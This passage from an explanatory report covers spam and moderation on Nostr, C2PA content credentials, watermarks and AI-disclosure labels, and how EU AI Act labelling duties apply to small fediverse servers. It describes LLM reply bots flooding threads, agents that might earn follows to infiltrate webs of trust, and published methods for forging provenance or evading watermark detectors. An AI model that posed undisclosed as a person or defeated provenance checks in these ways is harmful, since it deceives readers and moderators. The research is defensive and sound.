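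Masnick would answer that the possibility of leaving matters even if few people leave. He gave the example of Gmail, which has to treat its users well because they can switch. But Google still decides which small mail servers can reach those users. Bluesky's relay has a similar power over small data servers. For now, refusing a server that sends spam barely affects Bluesky's users, because they follow hardly anyone on it. If many honest people moved to independent servers, Bluesky would have to weigh each refusal as Mastodon's operators do.

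## Nostr: filtering where nothing can be removed

Bluesky can remove a post for almost everyone because almost everyone still uses its systems. The pseudonymous developer fiatjaf designed Nostr ("Notes and Other Stuff Transmitted by Relays") so that nobody would have that power. According to the FOSDEM talk *nostr notes and other stuff transmitted by relays* (2025), Nostr was invented at the end of 2019 and was meant to be a "censorship-resistant global social network". *An Empirical Analysis of the Nostr Social Network* (Wei and Tyson, 2024) puts the launch in 2022 and mentions significant funding from Jack Dorsey, who had also started Bluesky.

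### Keys, notes and relays

A Nostr account is a pair of keys that the user's client generates. The user keeps the private key secret, and other people use the public key as the user's address. No server issues the account, so no operator can cancel it.

Under *NIP-01*, the basic specification, whatever a user publishes is an event, a small record that includes the user's public key, the time, a number for the type of event, and the text. The user's client runs the record through a hash function to get the event's identifier, then signs the identifier with the user's private key. Users call a short text post a note. Kaiser (2026) explains in *Artio*, a master's thesis at the University of Bern, that more than a hundred other specifications exist but developers may ignore all of them.

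Lena's client sends the note to several relays, which are servers that store notes and send them out on request. Relays do not pass notes to one another. If Omar follows Lena, his client asks each relay on his list for notes signed with her key. If they have no relay in common, they cannot see each other's notes. *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) says it is unpredictable who will see which message, and quotes fiatjaf's advice to "embrace the inherent chaos".

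Most people post to many relays so that they don't miss each other. Wei and Tyson collected 17.8 million posts from 712 relays in the second half of 2023 and found an average of 34.6 copies of each. When they simulated the loss of the 30 relays with the most posts, over 90% of posts were still available, and 71% were still available after the loss of the top 50.

But a surviving copy of a note may have few readers. In March 2024 fiatjaf conceded that when people subscribe to a small set of relays and expect to get everything from them, the network becomes centralised very fast, and that this was "the reality today". Operators of popular relays could therefore hide a note from many people without being able to delete every copy.

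### Why a deletion is only a request

If Lena regrets a note, her client can publish a deletion request, another signed event that identifies the note. The specification recommends that relays delete the note and clients hide it, but a relay that ignores or never receives the request keeps its copy. Relays should honour a request only if the note's author signed it. This prevents the forged cancels that plagued Usenet, but also means no moderator can send a request on someone else's behalf.

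A relay operator can still delete its copy of a post and refuse everything from Lena's key. But fiatjaf (2024) had seen people post to 17 or 25 relays, and a ban on one left the copies on the others in place. A banned Mastodon user has to move to another server, whereas these Nostr users can keep posting to the other relays they already use.

The difficulty of removing posts from Nostr protects a dissident, but also a man who posts a fake sexual image of a colleague. She would have to ask the operator of every relay that holds the image to delete it, and Wei and Tyson note that it is difficult to find where a post's copies are. Even finding the operators may be hard. Kaiser found that users had listed 8,420 relays, but only 3,295 had valid addresses. A relay's description can include its operator's key, but nobody checks it, so an operator can list somebody else's key.

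### Tools that nobody has to use

Several optional specifications help with abuse. A user can report a note or an account as spam, impersonation or illegal material by publishing a signed event. Anyone can also publish labels, much as Bluesky's labelers do. A relay can require clients to prove which key they are using by signing a challenge, and can then limit access to members or paying customers. It can also require proof of work, a small computing task, for each note.

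Each relay and client decides which of these to use. Reports are the easiest to abuse, because someone who can create a thousand keys to post spam can create a thousand more to report an honest user. They are useful mainly when they come from people the operator or reader already trusts.

### Bots in the replies

Moss, a Nostr user, gives the fullest account of its spam, describing three "spam wars". The first filled the global feed, which showed everyone's posts, until early users left and people gave up on the feed. In the second, in 2024, bots replied to every post, and many users left for a time. In the third, undated, batches of accounts posting "GM" (good morning) in the hope of tips got into the networks of trusted accounts that people had built to keep spam out. This is one person's history and gives no counts, but others complained about the replies at the time. fiatjaf (2024) wrote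 in April that people could read replies only from "safe" relays, and that there were not enough of them.

The reply bots were easy to build. One hobbyist with limited coding experience used free tools and Google's Gemini to run several, including a joke president and a supportive granny. Every two to five minutes, each bot picked a recent reply at random and answered it, which comes to 288 to 720 replies a day. Together they earned about 1,000 satoshi a day in tips, or very roughly a dollar (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin). Other users reported each bot as spam between 5 and 11 times, and the hobbyist stopped them out of guilt.

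Some automated accounts are more welcome. One user who noticed more AI agents on Nostr did not object to them as long as they behaved and were useful, and had tipped some. The profile of Colony-0, an agent that replied, identifies it as AI.

Users first muted a phrase that one spammer's replies had in common, but the spammer dropped it. Muting accounts also fails because a bot can use an unlimited number of keys, as *The only solution to Nostr spam* (fiatjaf, November 2025) pointed out. Filtering on the reader's device works better, but the device must first download everything it hides. Many relays also return at most 500 replies to a query, so if a spammer posts more than that in a thread, a simple relay may return only spam, and readers won't see the real replies.

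fiatjaf's solution is to filter at the relay. Each user publishes a list of the relays where they read replies, and well-behaved clients send replies there. If Lena chooses a relay that rejects throwaway keys, she sees no spam, and neither does anyone who opens her thread. If she chooses badly, her visitors see the spam too and may stop coming. fiatjaf wants clients to choose sensible relays for people who don't care about settings. This would work only if relays had some way of telling a throwaway key from a new person's key.

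### Proof of work and email postage

One way to filter notes is to require computation for each one. Under Nostr's proof of work, the client adds a number to the note and computes its identifier. If the identifier, written in binary, does not begin with enough zeros, the client changes the number and tries again. Each additional zero doubles the expected number of attempts, so a difficulty of 20 bits takes 2²⁰, or about a million, hashes on average, while the relay can check the result with one.

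A phone that computes a million hashes a second needs about a second. A spammer with hardware that does five billion a second can prepare a million notes in

10⁶ × 2²⁰ ÷ (5 × 10⁹) ≈ 210 seconds

If that hardware rents for 50 cents an hour, the million notes cost about three cents, roughly what Czybik and colleagues spent on one personalised phishing email. Raising the difficulty hurts the phone's owner first:

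| Difficulty | One note on the phone | A million notes on the spammer's hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second | 3.5 minutes |
| 24 bits | 17 seconds | 56 minutes |
| 28 bits | 4.5 minutes | 15 hours |

At a difficulty of 28 bits, the spammer still pays only about $7.50, while Lena waits four and a half minutes to post "good morning". The spammer's hardware is 5,000 times faster than her phone at any difficulty. She could pay someone else to do the hashing, because the note's identifier does not depend on her signature, but she could just as well pay the relay.

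Engineers had the same argument about proof of work for email two decades ago. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed in 1992 that senders should solve a puzzle for each message, and Adam Back's hashcash later measured the work by counting leading zeros in a hash, as Nostr does. In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They assumed that spammers controlled a million hijacked computers and set a target of reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email. To meet that target, each hijacked machine could send only 250 emails a day, so each puzzle had to take about 346 seconds (the 86,400 seconds in a day ÷ 250). An average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, so honest users would have only about four times the capacity they needed.

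Averages also understated how much some users sent. Using logs from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton found that the necessary hourly limits would obstruct between 5% and 13% of legitimate users.

Nostr's position is probably worse. A hashcash puzzle covers one recipient, so a spammer must solve another for each reader, whereas a Nostr spammer does the work once for a note that everyone who opens the thread may see. moonsettler (2025), in *The Spam problem of Bitcoin and Unpermissioned Broadcast Networks in general*, argues that broadcasting favours spammers because reaching a crowd is worth more to them than a conversation is to the people having it. In the same discussion, gmaxwell suspects that most Nostr messages are worth so little to their senders that a relay cannot charge enough for them to deter anyone.

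Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, accepted Laurie and Clayton's figures but varied the required computing time with the sender's reputation. In their simulation, a newcomer needed 350 seconds of computing for each email and an established sender needed 10. One detected spam returned the sender to the 350-second requirement for the next 14 emails. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per email, and honest senders, allowing for a 1% false-alarm rate, spent an average of 52.

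On a Nostr relay, the same rules would require about 82 minutes of computing from a newcomer with an ordinary computer for the first 14 notes. A bot could use those 14 notes for model-written remarks about the weather, then post spam at the lower work requirement until somebody noticed. Liu and Camp's further tests suggest that the filter's accuracy is not critical if the two work requirements are well chosen, but the filter has to recognise some of the spam for the requirement to rise at all.

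Back suggested requiring proof of work only for first contact between strangers. *Proof-of-work analysis* (Laurie, 2004) replied that this might change the numbers but would bring "lots of complications". Nostr now has something close to it. fiatjaf recommends proof-of-work relays as a fallback for people who cannot meet a recipient's other conditions, so regular contacts never have to use them.

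### An entry fee

Some relays charge money instead. In Wei and Tyson's data 87 of 712 did, usually as a single fee for permission to post. Of these, 35% charged less than 1,000 satoshi, about $0.45 at the time, which is too little to fund much and looks intended to keep spammers out. Another 15% charged more than 10,000 satoshi. (The paper converts this to $45, but at its own exchange rate it is $4.50.)

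Honest users fare much better under a one-time fee than under proof of work. Someone who posts ten notes a day for a year on a 45-cent relay pays about a hundredth of a cent per note. A spammer whose key the operator bans after 20 notes pays more than two cents each, and 10,000 such keys would cost $4,500. The operator still has to spot the spam, though, which takes longer when the replies are well written. Lena would also have to pay about $15, in bitcoin, to post to 34 such relays.

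Fees help keep relays open. Most paid relays with 50 to 1,000 users could cover their estimated costs, while 95% of free relays could not cover theirs from tips.

### Webs of trust

A web of trust admits people because of who follows them. dcs describes a relay whose operator enters their own key and chooses how many steps of following to allow. Suppose Ruth runs one and allows two steps, so it accepts the people she follows and the people they follow. A stricter version would accept an account that she doesn't follow only if at least two of the people she follows do:

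| Account | Followed by | Two steps | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam | Ruth | Accept | Accept |
| Tess | Ruth | Accept | Accept |
| Uma | Sam | Accept | Refuse |
| Vik | Sam and Tess | Accept | Accept |
| Will | Tess | Accept | Refuse |
| Zoe, a newcomer | Will | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10,000 spam keys | One another | Refuse | Refuse |

The spam keys gain nothing by following one another, however many there are, because no path leads to them from Ruth. This is the best result of any method here, and it takes no computing power or money. But the relay also shuts out Zoe, a real person with a real friend. Because she can't be heard without followers, she has no way to gain them. Ruth could let Zoe in by allowing three steps. According to dcs, this setting can admit thousands of keys, and if Ruth allowed a fourth step, each of them could let in others by mistake.

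The web also fails if someone in it is careless or dishonest. If Sam follows all 10,000 spam keys, Ruth's two-step relay accepts them all. Moss describes the "GM" accounts getting in this way, through a few accounts that followed most of them. The stricter rule would stop Sam from letting the spam keys in by himself, but it would disadvantage Uma and Will. *wisp ios*, an iPhone client, can limit feeds to accounts the reader follows and accounts those accounts follow, with a minimum of ten mutual followers. If that means ten people the reader follows, a reader who follows only nine would see nobody new.

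Language models make this weakness easier to exploit. An agent that makes agreeable conversation for a month can earn follows from people who never ask whether it is human, and then bring in other agents.

Hyphanet, the original Freenet, is an anonymous publishing network that faced this problem more than a decade ago. Its users share whom they block as well as whom they trust. According to *The path towards decentralized moderation*, disrupting a discussion usually scales better than blocking people one at a time, but sharing blocks between users reverses that advantage. If Ruth trusted Sam, his block on a spammer could protect her before the spammer reached her. But a mistaken block would spread just as far, as it does through Bluesky's popular blocklists.

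### Proving "a person, once"

A personhood credential would let Zoe show that she is a real person who has not joined before, without giving her name or knowing anybody. She visits an issuer, perhaps a passport office, which checks that she is a person and has not already received a credential. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs it in scrambled form without learning what it is.

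When Zoe joins Ruth's relay, her phone combines the secret with the relay's name to produce a code. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the relay that the code comes from a signed secret without revealing the secret. If Ruth bans Zoe and Zoe returns with a new key, the code will be the same, so the relay can refuse her. Her code on another relay is different, so the two operators cannot match the codes. The issuer knows her name but cannot match them either, because it never saw the secret.

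A spammer who wanted 10,000 accounts on Ruth's relay would need credentials from 10,000 people. Some people would sell or lend theirs, but collecting them would be slower and more expensive than generating keys. The credential would help control abuse more than establish provenance. It would limit how many accounts Zoe could run, but it would not show who wrote a note, since she could let a model post under her name all day.

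It is hard to find a suitable issuer. Governments have the best records, but a dissident may not want to ask one for permission to speak, and many people have no documents. Companies could verify people with biometrics. World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises, but people can't replace their iris data if it leaks. An issuer could also refuse credentials to people it dislikes or issue them to people who don't exist. A relay could reduce that power by accepting several issuers, but if it accepted five, one person might get five accounts.

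moonsettler objects to the whole approach of making identity costly, which most of the internet has chosen. In that account it has been catastrophic for privacy because it extended state surveillance through the big technology companies. A credential that hides the name answers part of this, as long as the issuer really cannot link it to its use.

### The case for speech that nobody can remove

Nostr's supporters would say it lacks a removal button by design. Their argument starts with the Mastodon operator, whose judgment may be worse than a large company's. If a network can delete a note for everyone, somebody has to decide which notes to delete, and that person can make mistakes, hold grudges or receive a court order from a bad government. Supporters would rather let the note exist and have each relay and reader decide whether to refuse it.

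On this view, a relay owner is free to refuse content. fiatjaf (2024), who wants more relays to filter, even wrote "Nostr is pro-censorship" above what appears to be another user's account of coming across child sexual abuse material on Nostr. But the design prevents one relay's refusal from binding everyone else.

The argument is strong for political speech and for most spam, where the harm comes from reading the note and a filter can prevent it. It is weaker when the note itself violates someone's privacy. If every relay that Omar uses rejects a fake sexual image of Lena, he won't see it, but her colleagues may still see it through other relays. Copies also survive on ordinary websites after a platform removes the original, but the platform can at least remove every copy on its own service.

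Even if no notes are deleted, people may not be heard. The spammer who put 500 replies into a thread hid the real ones, and a model can now write all 500 differently. Relays that want to keep conversations readable have to reject some notes, and the easiest to reject are those from people nobody knows yet.

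## Marking origin: content credentials and disclosure tags

The signature on a Nostr note shows only which key published it. If Lena posts a picture of a flooded street, her signature is valid whether the picture is a photograph or the output of an image model. A signed Bluesky post refers to its picture by hash, so its signature also proves exactly which file the account posted, but not its origin. Evidence of how the picture was made has to come from whoever made it and stay with the picture as servers copy it.

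There are three ways to mark an item's origin. The tool that makes a picture or audio clip can write a signed record into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside its contents. It can also hide a watermark, a faint pattern that software can detect, in the pixels or the sound. Or the publisher can declare that AI made the item, as podcasters do with the RSS disclosure tag and PieFed's authors do with its label. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, examined signed metadata, watermarks and the kind of perceptual hashing that hotlines use against illegal images. It found that none of them is foolproof, although Microsoft helped to found the coalition behind the signed records.

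### What a manifest contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, publishes the main standard for signed metadata. It calls the signed record a manifest, or a Content Credential when addressing the general public.

Suppose Nadia's picture of a flood that never happened comes from a commercial image model that follows the standard. The model's software first writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One records that the software created the picture and sets the digitalSourceType field to "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", the standard term for the output of a trained model. In its implementation guidance, C2PA requires this field whenever a tool creates new content.

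The software then adds a hash of the picture to the manifest. If anyone later changes a single pixel, the hash will no longer match. The software also hashes the assertions, gathers those hashes into a summary called the claim, and signs the claim with a private key, so changing an assertion breaks the signature. If Nadia later edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new record and keeps the old one, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials*.

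The manifest includes a certificate to show whose key made the signature. In it, a certification authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular product. A time-stamping service can add a signed date, so the signature remains valid after the certificate expires. Tom's app recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and traces the certificate back to an authority on C2PA's trust list.

If every check succeeds, Tom knows that a listed product signed these statements about this file and that nobody has changed the protected parts since, but not that the statements are true. C2PA makes the same distinction in its explainer and adds that the record may be incomplete, for example because someone cropped the picture in a program that doesn't support manifests. Similarly, a DMARC pass on an email doesn't show that the message is true.

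### From the model to a screenshot

Nadia now posts the flood picture on a Mastodon server. Mastodon re-encodes the pictures its own users upload and discards nearly all their metadata, so the manifest disappears at the first server. Even if Mastodon kept the manifest, its hash would no longer match the re-encoded file.

Other fediverse programs also remove metadata. GoToSocial removes what metadata it can from media files. Akkoma has an upload filter that removes all non-essential metadata by default, though an operator can limit it to location data. Removing metadata protects users' privacy, since a phone may record the coordinates of someone's home in every photograph taken there.

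Pixelfed, the fediverse's photo-sharing program, is moving towards showing some of this data. Under a proposal for the fediverse, *FEP-ee3a*, an app would read a photograph's camera details, ask the user's permission, and send them to other servers as separate fields. In the discussion, the Pixelfed project said it would display such data for users who opt in and that it wanted to federate it. But these are ordinary unsigned camera details that anyone can edit. Sharing them would help people find pictures taken with a certain lens, but it wouldn't prove that the lens was used.

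Bluesky leaves metadata removal to the client app. Its documentation has advised developers to do this before uploading, and its own app shrinks and re-encodes pictures. The data server stores whatever file it receives, so another app could upload Nadia's picture with the manifest intact, but readers would still normally see a resized copy without it.

If Nadia wrote "made with AI" in the post or the alt text, the copies sent to other servers include those words. But if somebody posts a screenshot of one copy, that screenshot is a new file with no connection to her post or anything she wrote there.

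| Stage | Signed manifest | Watermark | Nadia's own statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| File from the model | Intact | Readable | None yet |
| Upload to her Mastodon server | Gone | Readable | In the post or alt text |
| Copies on other servers | Gone | Readable | Still with the post |
| Screenshot of a copy | Gone | Probably readable | Lost, unless it is visible in the screenshot |

The C2PA standard partly addresses the loss of manifests with what it calls a durable credential. A watermark in the content contains an identifier, and a copy of the manifest stays in an online store. Software that can read the watermark uses the identifier to retrieve the manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends this pairing because a manifest can describe an edit precisely but is easy to lose, while a watermark holds little information but lasts longer.

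Keeping manifests in a separate store moves the evidence off the open network. If the company that owns the image model runs the store, readers on a volunteer's server depend on that company to keep the manifest available. Young and colleagues want more research on whether stores should be pooled in one place or spread among many operators.

### How well watermarks survive

In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested Pixel Seal, Meta's most robust image watermark, on 500 pictures from an open image model. They used it to hide a 256-bit message in each picture, then damaged the pictures in ways that resemble ordinary sharing. They counted a watermark as detected if the software recovered at least 75% of the bits.

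Compressing the pictures as JPEGs at quality 80 left at least 97.3% of the bits correct in every picture. Cropping 10% and resizing left at least 90.2% correct. A simulated screenshot, which shrank, compressed and enlarged the picture, left at least 90.6% correct. The software therefore detected all 500 watermarks after each kind of damage.

On pictures without a watermark, it recovered 50.2% of the bits on average, about what guessing would produce. The 75% threshold requires 192 correct bits out of 256. If every bit were an independent coin toss, an unmarked picture would reach that threshold less than once in a trillion times, so false alarms should be extremely rare even on a large network.

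These results cover one watermark under mild damage. Someone trying to remove a watermark can use much more effective methods than a screenshot. The winning method in a 2024 competition removed nearly all the watermarks with little loss of quality, and Young and colleagues cite later work in which AI image editing broke watermarks designed to withstand ordinary distortion. Visible marks are even easier to remove, and many tools for erasing the logo on videos from OpenAI's Sora 2 appeared online in October 2025.

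A watermark is also useless to someone who can't detect it. Some companies keep their detectors private, and others license them to selected groups, such as journalists and large platforms, that seldom include a volunteer who runs a server for 500 users. A public detector would help the volunteer, but it would also help attackers, who can alter a picture slightly, test it, and repeat until the detector finds nothing. Young and colleagues advise companies to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before making their detectors public.

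Many image generators add no mark. Nemecek and colleagues cite an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which only 38% of the AI image generators surveyed had adequate watermarking, and 18% used C2PA-style labelling.

### Credentials on the wrong picture

Nemecek and colleagues also tested whether they could make a generated picture pass as a person's work. They attached an honest manifest to one set of the 500 watermarked pictures. Another set got a manifest that recorded only an edit in a photo program and left out the field for the picture's origin. Both manifests were cryptographically valid on every picture.

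They then submitted one picture to Content Credentials Verify, the public checking site. The site identified the picture as AI-generated when it carried the honest manifest, but as edited by a person when it carried the misleading one. The site warned that it did not recognise the certificate, which the researchers had made themselves, but a certificate from a listed product would have removed the warning.

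C2PA requires a tool to state the origin of new content, but somebody could still hide that a picture was AI-generated by making a small edit in a compliant editing program. The program receives a finished picture, and the standard does not require it to look for a watermark before signing.

Checking the manifest and the watermark together exposes the contradiction between them. Nemecek and colleagues correctly classified all 3,500 test files by checking whether each had a valid manifest, what the manifest disclosed, and whether the pixels contained a watermark. A server operator could run the same check only with access to the watermark detector, which would find nothing if the generator had not added a watermark.

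Cameras can sign false records too. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI image as if the camera had taken it. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid and another tool, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation.

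The standard makes checking for revoked certificates optional because of privacy concerns. The only method it allows is to ask an online service about a single certificate, which can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that downloading a whole list of revoked certificates would be more private, but the standard forbids it.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* argues that a reader's app need not check whether a certificate has been revoked, because a time-stamp shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. This depends on the time-stamp being the original, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can replace it undetected because nothing in the signed data refers to it.

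They also changed the location in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified checking tool displayed the false location without a warning. The phone stores its GPS coordinates in an "exclusion range", a part of the file that the hash skips so that people can later remove private details without breaking the signature. A fediverse server could use this range to delete a user's home address and keep the manifest, as long as it didn't change the picture itself, but anyone could also use it to insert a false address.

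Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. Microsoft's researchers, however, think a manifest can give high confidence if a secure online service signs it and a watermark links back to it, but not if an ordinary offline camera signs it.

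Marks can also be used to discredit a real picture, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack. Suppose a protester photographs a policeman striking somebody. An opponent could use an AI tool to retouch a patch of sky, let the tool mark the file as AI-altered, and circulate that copy as proof that the event never happened. The mark would be accurate even though the event was real. Young and colleagues want verification sites to show which part of a picture changed, but a picture on Mastodon would seldom still have a manifest for readers to inspect.

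### Declaring AI text on web pages

Text is harder to mark than pictures. In January 2026, version 2.3 of the standard extended manifests to plain text documents, according to C2PA, but a fediverse post is a database entry rather than a document that people pass around. Text watermarks shape a model's choice of words. Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing defeats all of them and that they perform worse on short passages. A Mastodon post is limited to 500 characters by default, so a publisher's own declaration is the only practical mark for most posts.

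In September 2023, Monahan proposed a nearly yes-or-no tag in *RFC Proposal* to mark a web page as AI-generated, partly because publishers feared that search engines would penalise AI text. Weekly (2026), a technologist who had represented the bank Capital One at W3C, proposed a finer version in January 2026 that could label any element of a page. A news site could then mark a human-written article as "none" and the AI summary beside it as "ai-generated".

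Weekly's idea led to the AI Content Disclosure Community Group, proposed at W3C on 2 February 2026. Its other chair is Doğu Abaris, a software engineer who was working on a similar scheme. Their two proposals describe nearly the same four levels in different words:

| AI's part in the text | Weekly's page label | Abaris's header |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | none |
| A person wrote it and AI helped or edited | ai-assisted | ai-modified |
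| AI wrote it and a person guided or reviewed it | ai-generated | ai-originated |
| AI wrote it with little or no human oversight | autonomous | machine-generated |

A page with several kinds of text can be labeled "mixed", according to Search Engine Journal. *AI Disclosure*, an add-on for the open-source website-building system Drupal, has a finer scale of nine grades, from "human_only" to "ai_deepfake". If programs use different scales, whoever runs an index will have to decide how the grades correspond before filtering by them.

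Participants were already questioning the boundaries between labels when Weekly and Abaris presented the idea in March, according to W3C's *Web & AI Interest Group* (2026). One asked about rough notes that someone gives an AI to write up, and Weekly agreed that this was probably the fuzziest part of the proposal. Another asked about data straight from a sensor. Weekly thought it would count as "autonomous", since nobody reviews it before publication. On that reading, Mastodon's bot for rainfall measurements would carry the same label as a bot that invents news stories, even though the measurements involve no AI.

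Fabien Gandon, who chaired the meeting, raised the more basic problem that good labelling formats had failed before because nobody had a reason to use them. Weekly mentioned legal duties as a possible incentive, and perhaps better visibility for pages that disclose. He also expected that within a few years all web content would have at least some AI assistance. If he is right, "ai-assisted" will tell readers very little, and the label will be useful mainly for showing whether a person reviewed the text.

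W3C community groups can publish reports, but hosting a group does not mean W3C endorses its reports. The AI Content Disclosure Community Group held its first public meeting on 11 May 2026 (W3C, *AI Content Disclosure Community Group*) and scheduled a vote to ratify its final draft report for 5 October (agenda, W3C, 2026). Even if ratified, the report would not be a full W3C Recommendation like ActivityPub.

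Abaris's own proposal uses the HTTP header, the block of information that a web server sends ahead of each page. The server could add a line stating the level of AI involvement, the model, its provider, and who reviewed the result. In the current version of *AI Content Disclosure Header*, Abaris (2026) warns that anyone can easily forge the line and that software must not rely on it for security decisions. The line covers the whole response, so it cannot label an article separately from its sidebar.

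Abaris submitted *AI Content Disclosure Header* to the IETF as an individual, and no working group has adopted it. The first version (Abaris, 2025) expired in November 2025. The second is dated 30 January 2026. Internet-Drafts last about six months, so it was due to lapse at the beginning of August unless he renewed it.

Neither proposal would work across the fediverse without further changes. When Ben's server fetches Alyssa's post, it stores the text but not the accompanying header, so his readers would never receive the disclosure. A label inside the text would also be lost at first, because Mastodon keeps only a short list of HTML elements and attributes from incoming posts. Developers would have to add a field to the post itself, as PieFed has done for its own label.

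### Who decides which signers count

C2PA maintains the trust list, which gives it considerable power over whose signatures readers will believe. A company that wants its product to produce trusted credentials must pass a conformance and security evaluation before an authority on the list can issue it a certificate. Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme certified products without technical review, relying largely on what companies reported about themselves, although C2PA describes the requirements as stringent.

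An earlier, interim list closed to new entries on 1 January 2026. C2PA says signatures made with certificates on that list still count under the older rules if the certificates were valid at the time. But Golaszewski and colleagues found a picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed the check in January 2025, while the same file failed a year later.

Volunteers can read credentials because the standard is free to use and open-source libraries exist. App developers can also choose a different list of signers. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says its separate list for publishers includes Agence France-Presse and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Choosing a list of signers is similar to choosing a blocklist or a labeler, and different apps could reasonably choose differently.

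Signing is much harder. A Mastodon server that resized Nadia's picture could in principle add a record of the resizing and sign it. But the operator would need a certificate, and C2PA may ask applicants for evidence from secure hardware, which is easier for a phone maker to provide than for volunteers running modified software on rented machines. A picture signed with a home-made certificate would get the same warning as Nemecek and colleagues' forgeries.

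For now, the practical option for a small server is to preserve an existing manifest instead of making a new one. The server would have to keep the original file beside the smaller copy, which takes more storage, and remove private details without damaging the signed parts. Volunteers may not get to even the work of displaying a manifest. A request for Wikipedia's media library to do so, *Display C2PA metadata when available on photos uploaded to Wikimedia Commons*, was still listed as open and awaiting triage on Wikimedia Phabricator.

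Content credentials could also disadvantage anonymous authors. The core C2PA standard doesn't require a person's name, and an ordinary certificate identifies the product that signed. C2PA gives the example of someone who films police violence and sends the footage to a human rights organisation, which removes the details that identify the person filming and keeps the rest of the record verifiable. But extensions allow people to add their identity, and World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that the system is built to share machine-readable data about creators as well as their work. If apps came to favour pictures with a named author, people who needed to stay anonymous would lose some of their audience, even without a rule against anonymity.

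### When there is no mark

C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without credentials. It says that adding them is optional and that nobody should judge a file purely by whether it has them. The World Privacy Forum warns that a missing credential can still lower trust in a file. A witness with an old phone, or one whose server strips metadata to protect her, would then look less credible than a company with a certified camera.

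Based on the audit figures, a reader can learn little from a missing mark. If half the pictures on a network are generated, 38% of those have a watermark, and every watermark survives and is readable, then 1,000 pictures would include 500 real ones and 310 generated ones without a watermark. A picture with no watermark would have a 38% chance of being generated (310 ÷ 810), down from 50%. If the reader looks only for C2PA-style labels, which 18% of the generators used, the chance for a picture without a label would be 45%.

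These figures assume that each generator produces an equal share of the pictures and that nobody removes marks on purpose. People who want to deceive will choose tools that don't add marks or will strip them out, so a missing mark is least informative about deceptive pictures, which matter most. On a server that deletes every manifest at upload, a missing manifest leaves the chance that a picture is AI-generated at 50%.

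## Laws written for platforms, applied to servers

Governments have begun to require the marks that many image generators leave out, and to give people a right to have fake sexual images of themselves removed. Most of these laws assume a company with staff and lawyers. Suppose that Marta, who lives in Portugal, runs a Mastodon server for birdwatchers. It has 3,000 users, most of them in the EU and a few hundred each in Britain and the United States. Members' donations pay an American hosting company. Marta is the only moderator, which is about average. IFTAS's 2025 survey found one moderator for every 3,500 active accounts.

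### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act has governed the disclosure of generated content since 2 August 2026. It assigns duties to providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. A deployer uses such a system. Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. Deployers must put a visible or audible label on deepfakes. They must also label generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless it has gone through editorial control or human review that goes beyond a spelling check.

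Marta does not make an AI model or generate her members' posts, so she is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Commission published its final guidance on 20 July as *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the Act does not cover hosting services, though the guidelines "strongly encourage" them to preserve marks and labels. Marta's software deletes most metadata from uploads, and she can lawfully leave it that way.

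Most of her members have no duty to label either. The Commission treats generating a deepfake and posting it on social media as a personal activity, outside the Act, unless the person regularly earns money from it. Nadia can therefore post her picture of an imaginary flood without a label if she makes such pictures as a hobby, but not if she regularly earns money from them. William Fry, an Irish law firm, describes guidance that reads the personal exception narrowly. Under that guidance, a deepfake of a local politician, shared to criticise the politician's decisions, qualifies only "at first glance". Under the Commission's test of regular earnings, though, an unpaid critic would probably not have to label it.

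People who publish for money have less room to avoid labelling. The definition of a deepfake covers people, places and events that could plausibly exist, and Mishcon de Reya lists realistic AI personas among the examples. A synthetic sports presenter with an invented name probably needs a label if the show earns regular income. This applies even to a producer outside the EU who can foresee European listeners.

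The guidelines also cover AI agents, which must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. The draft disclosure record for Bluesky agents covers much the same information. The duty to disclose falls on the provider, and the exception for personal use protects only deployers. Read literally, the Act could therefore require a hobbyist in the EU who builds a reply bot to make it identify itself, even if the bot earns no money.

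The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, which COBALT, another law firm, identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The Omnibus delayed the rules on high-risk AI but made only one change to Article 50. According to Ropes & Gray, generative systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. From December 2026, the Omnibus also bans "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people.

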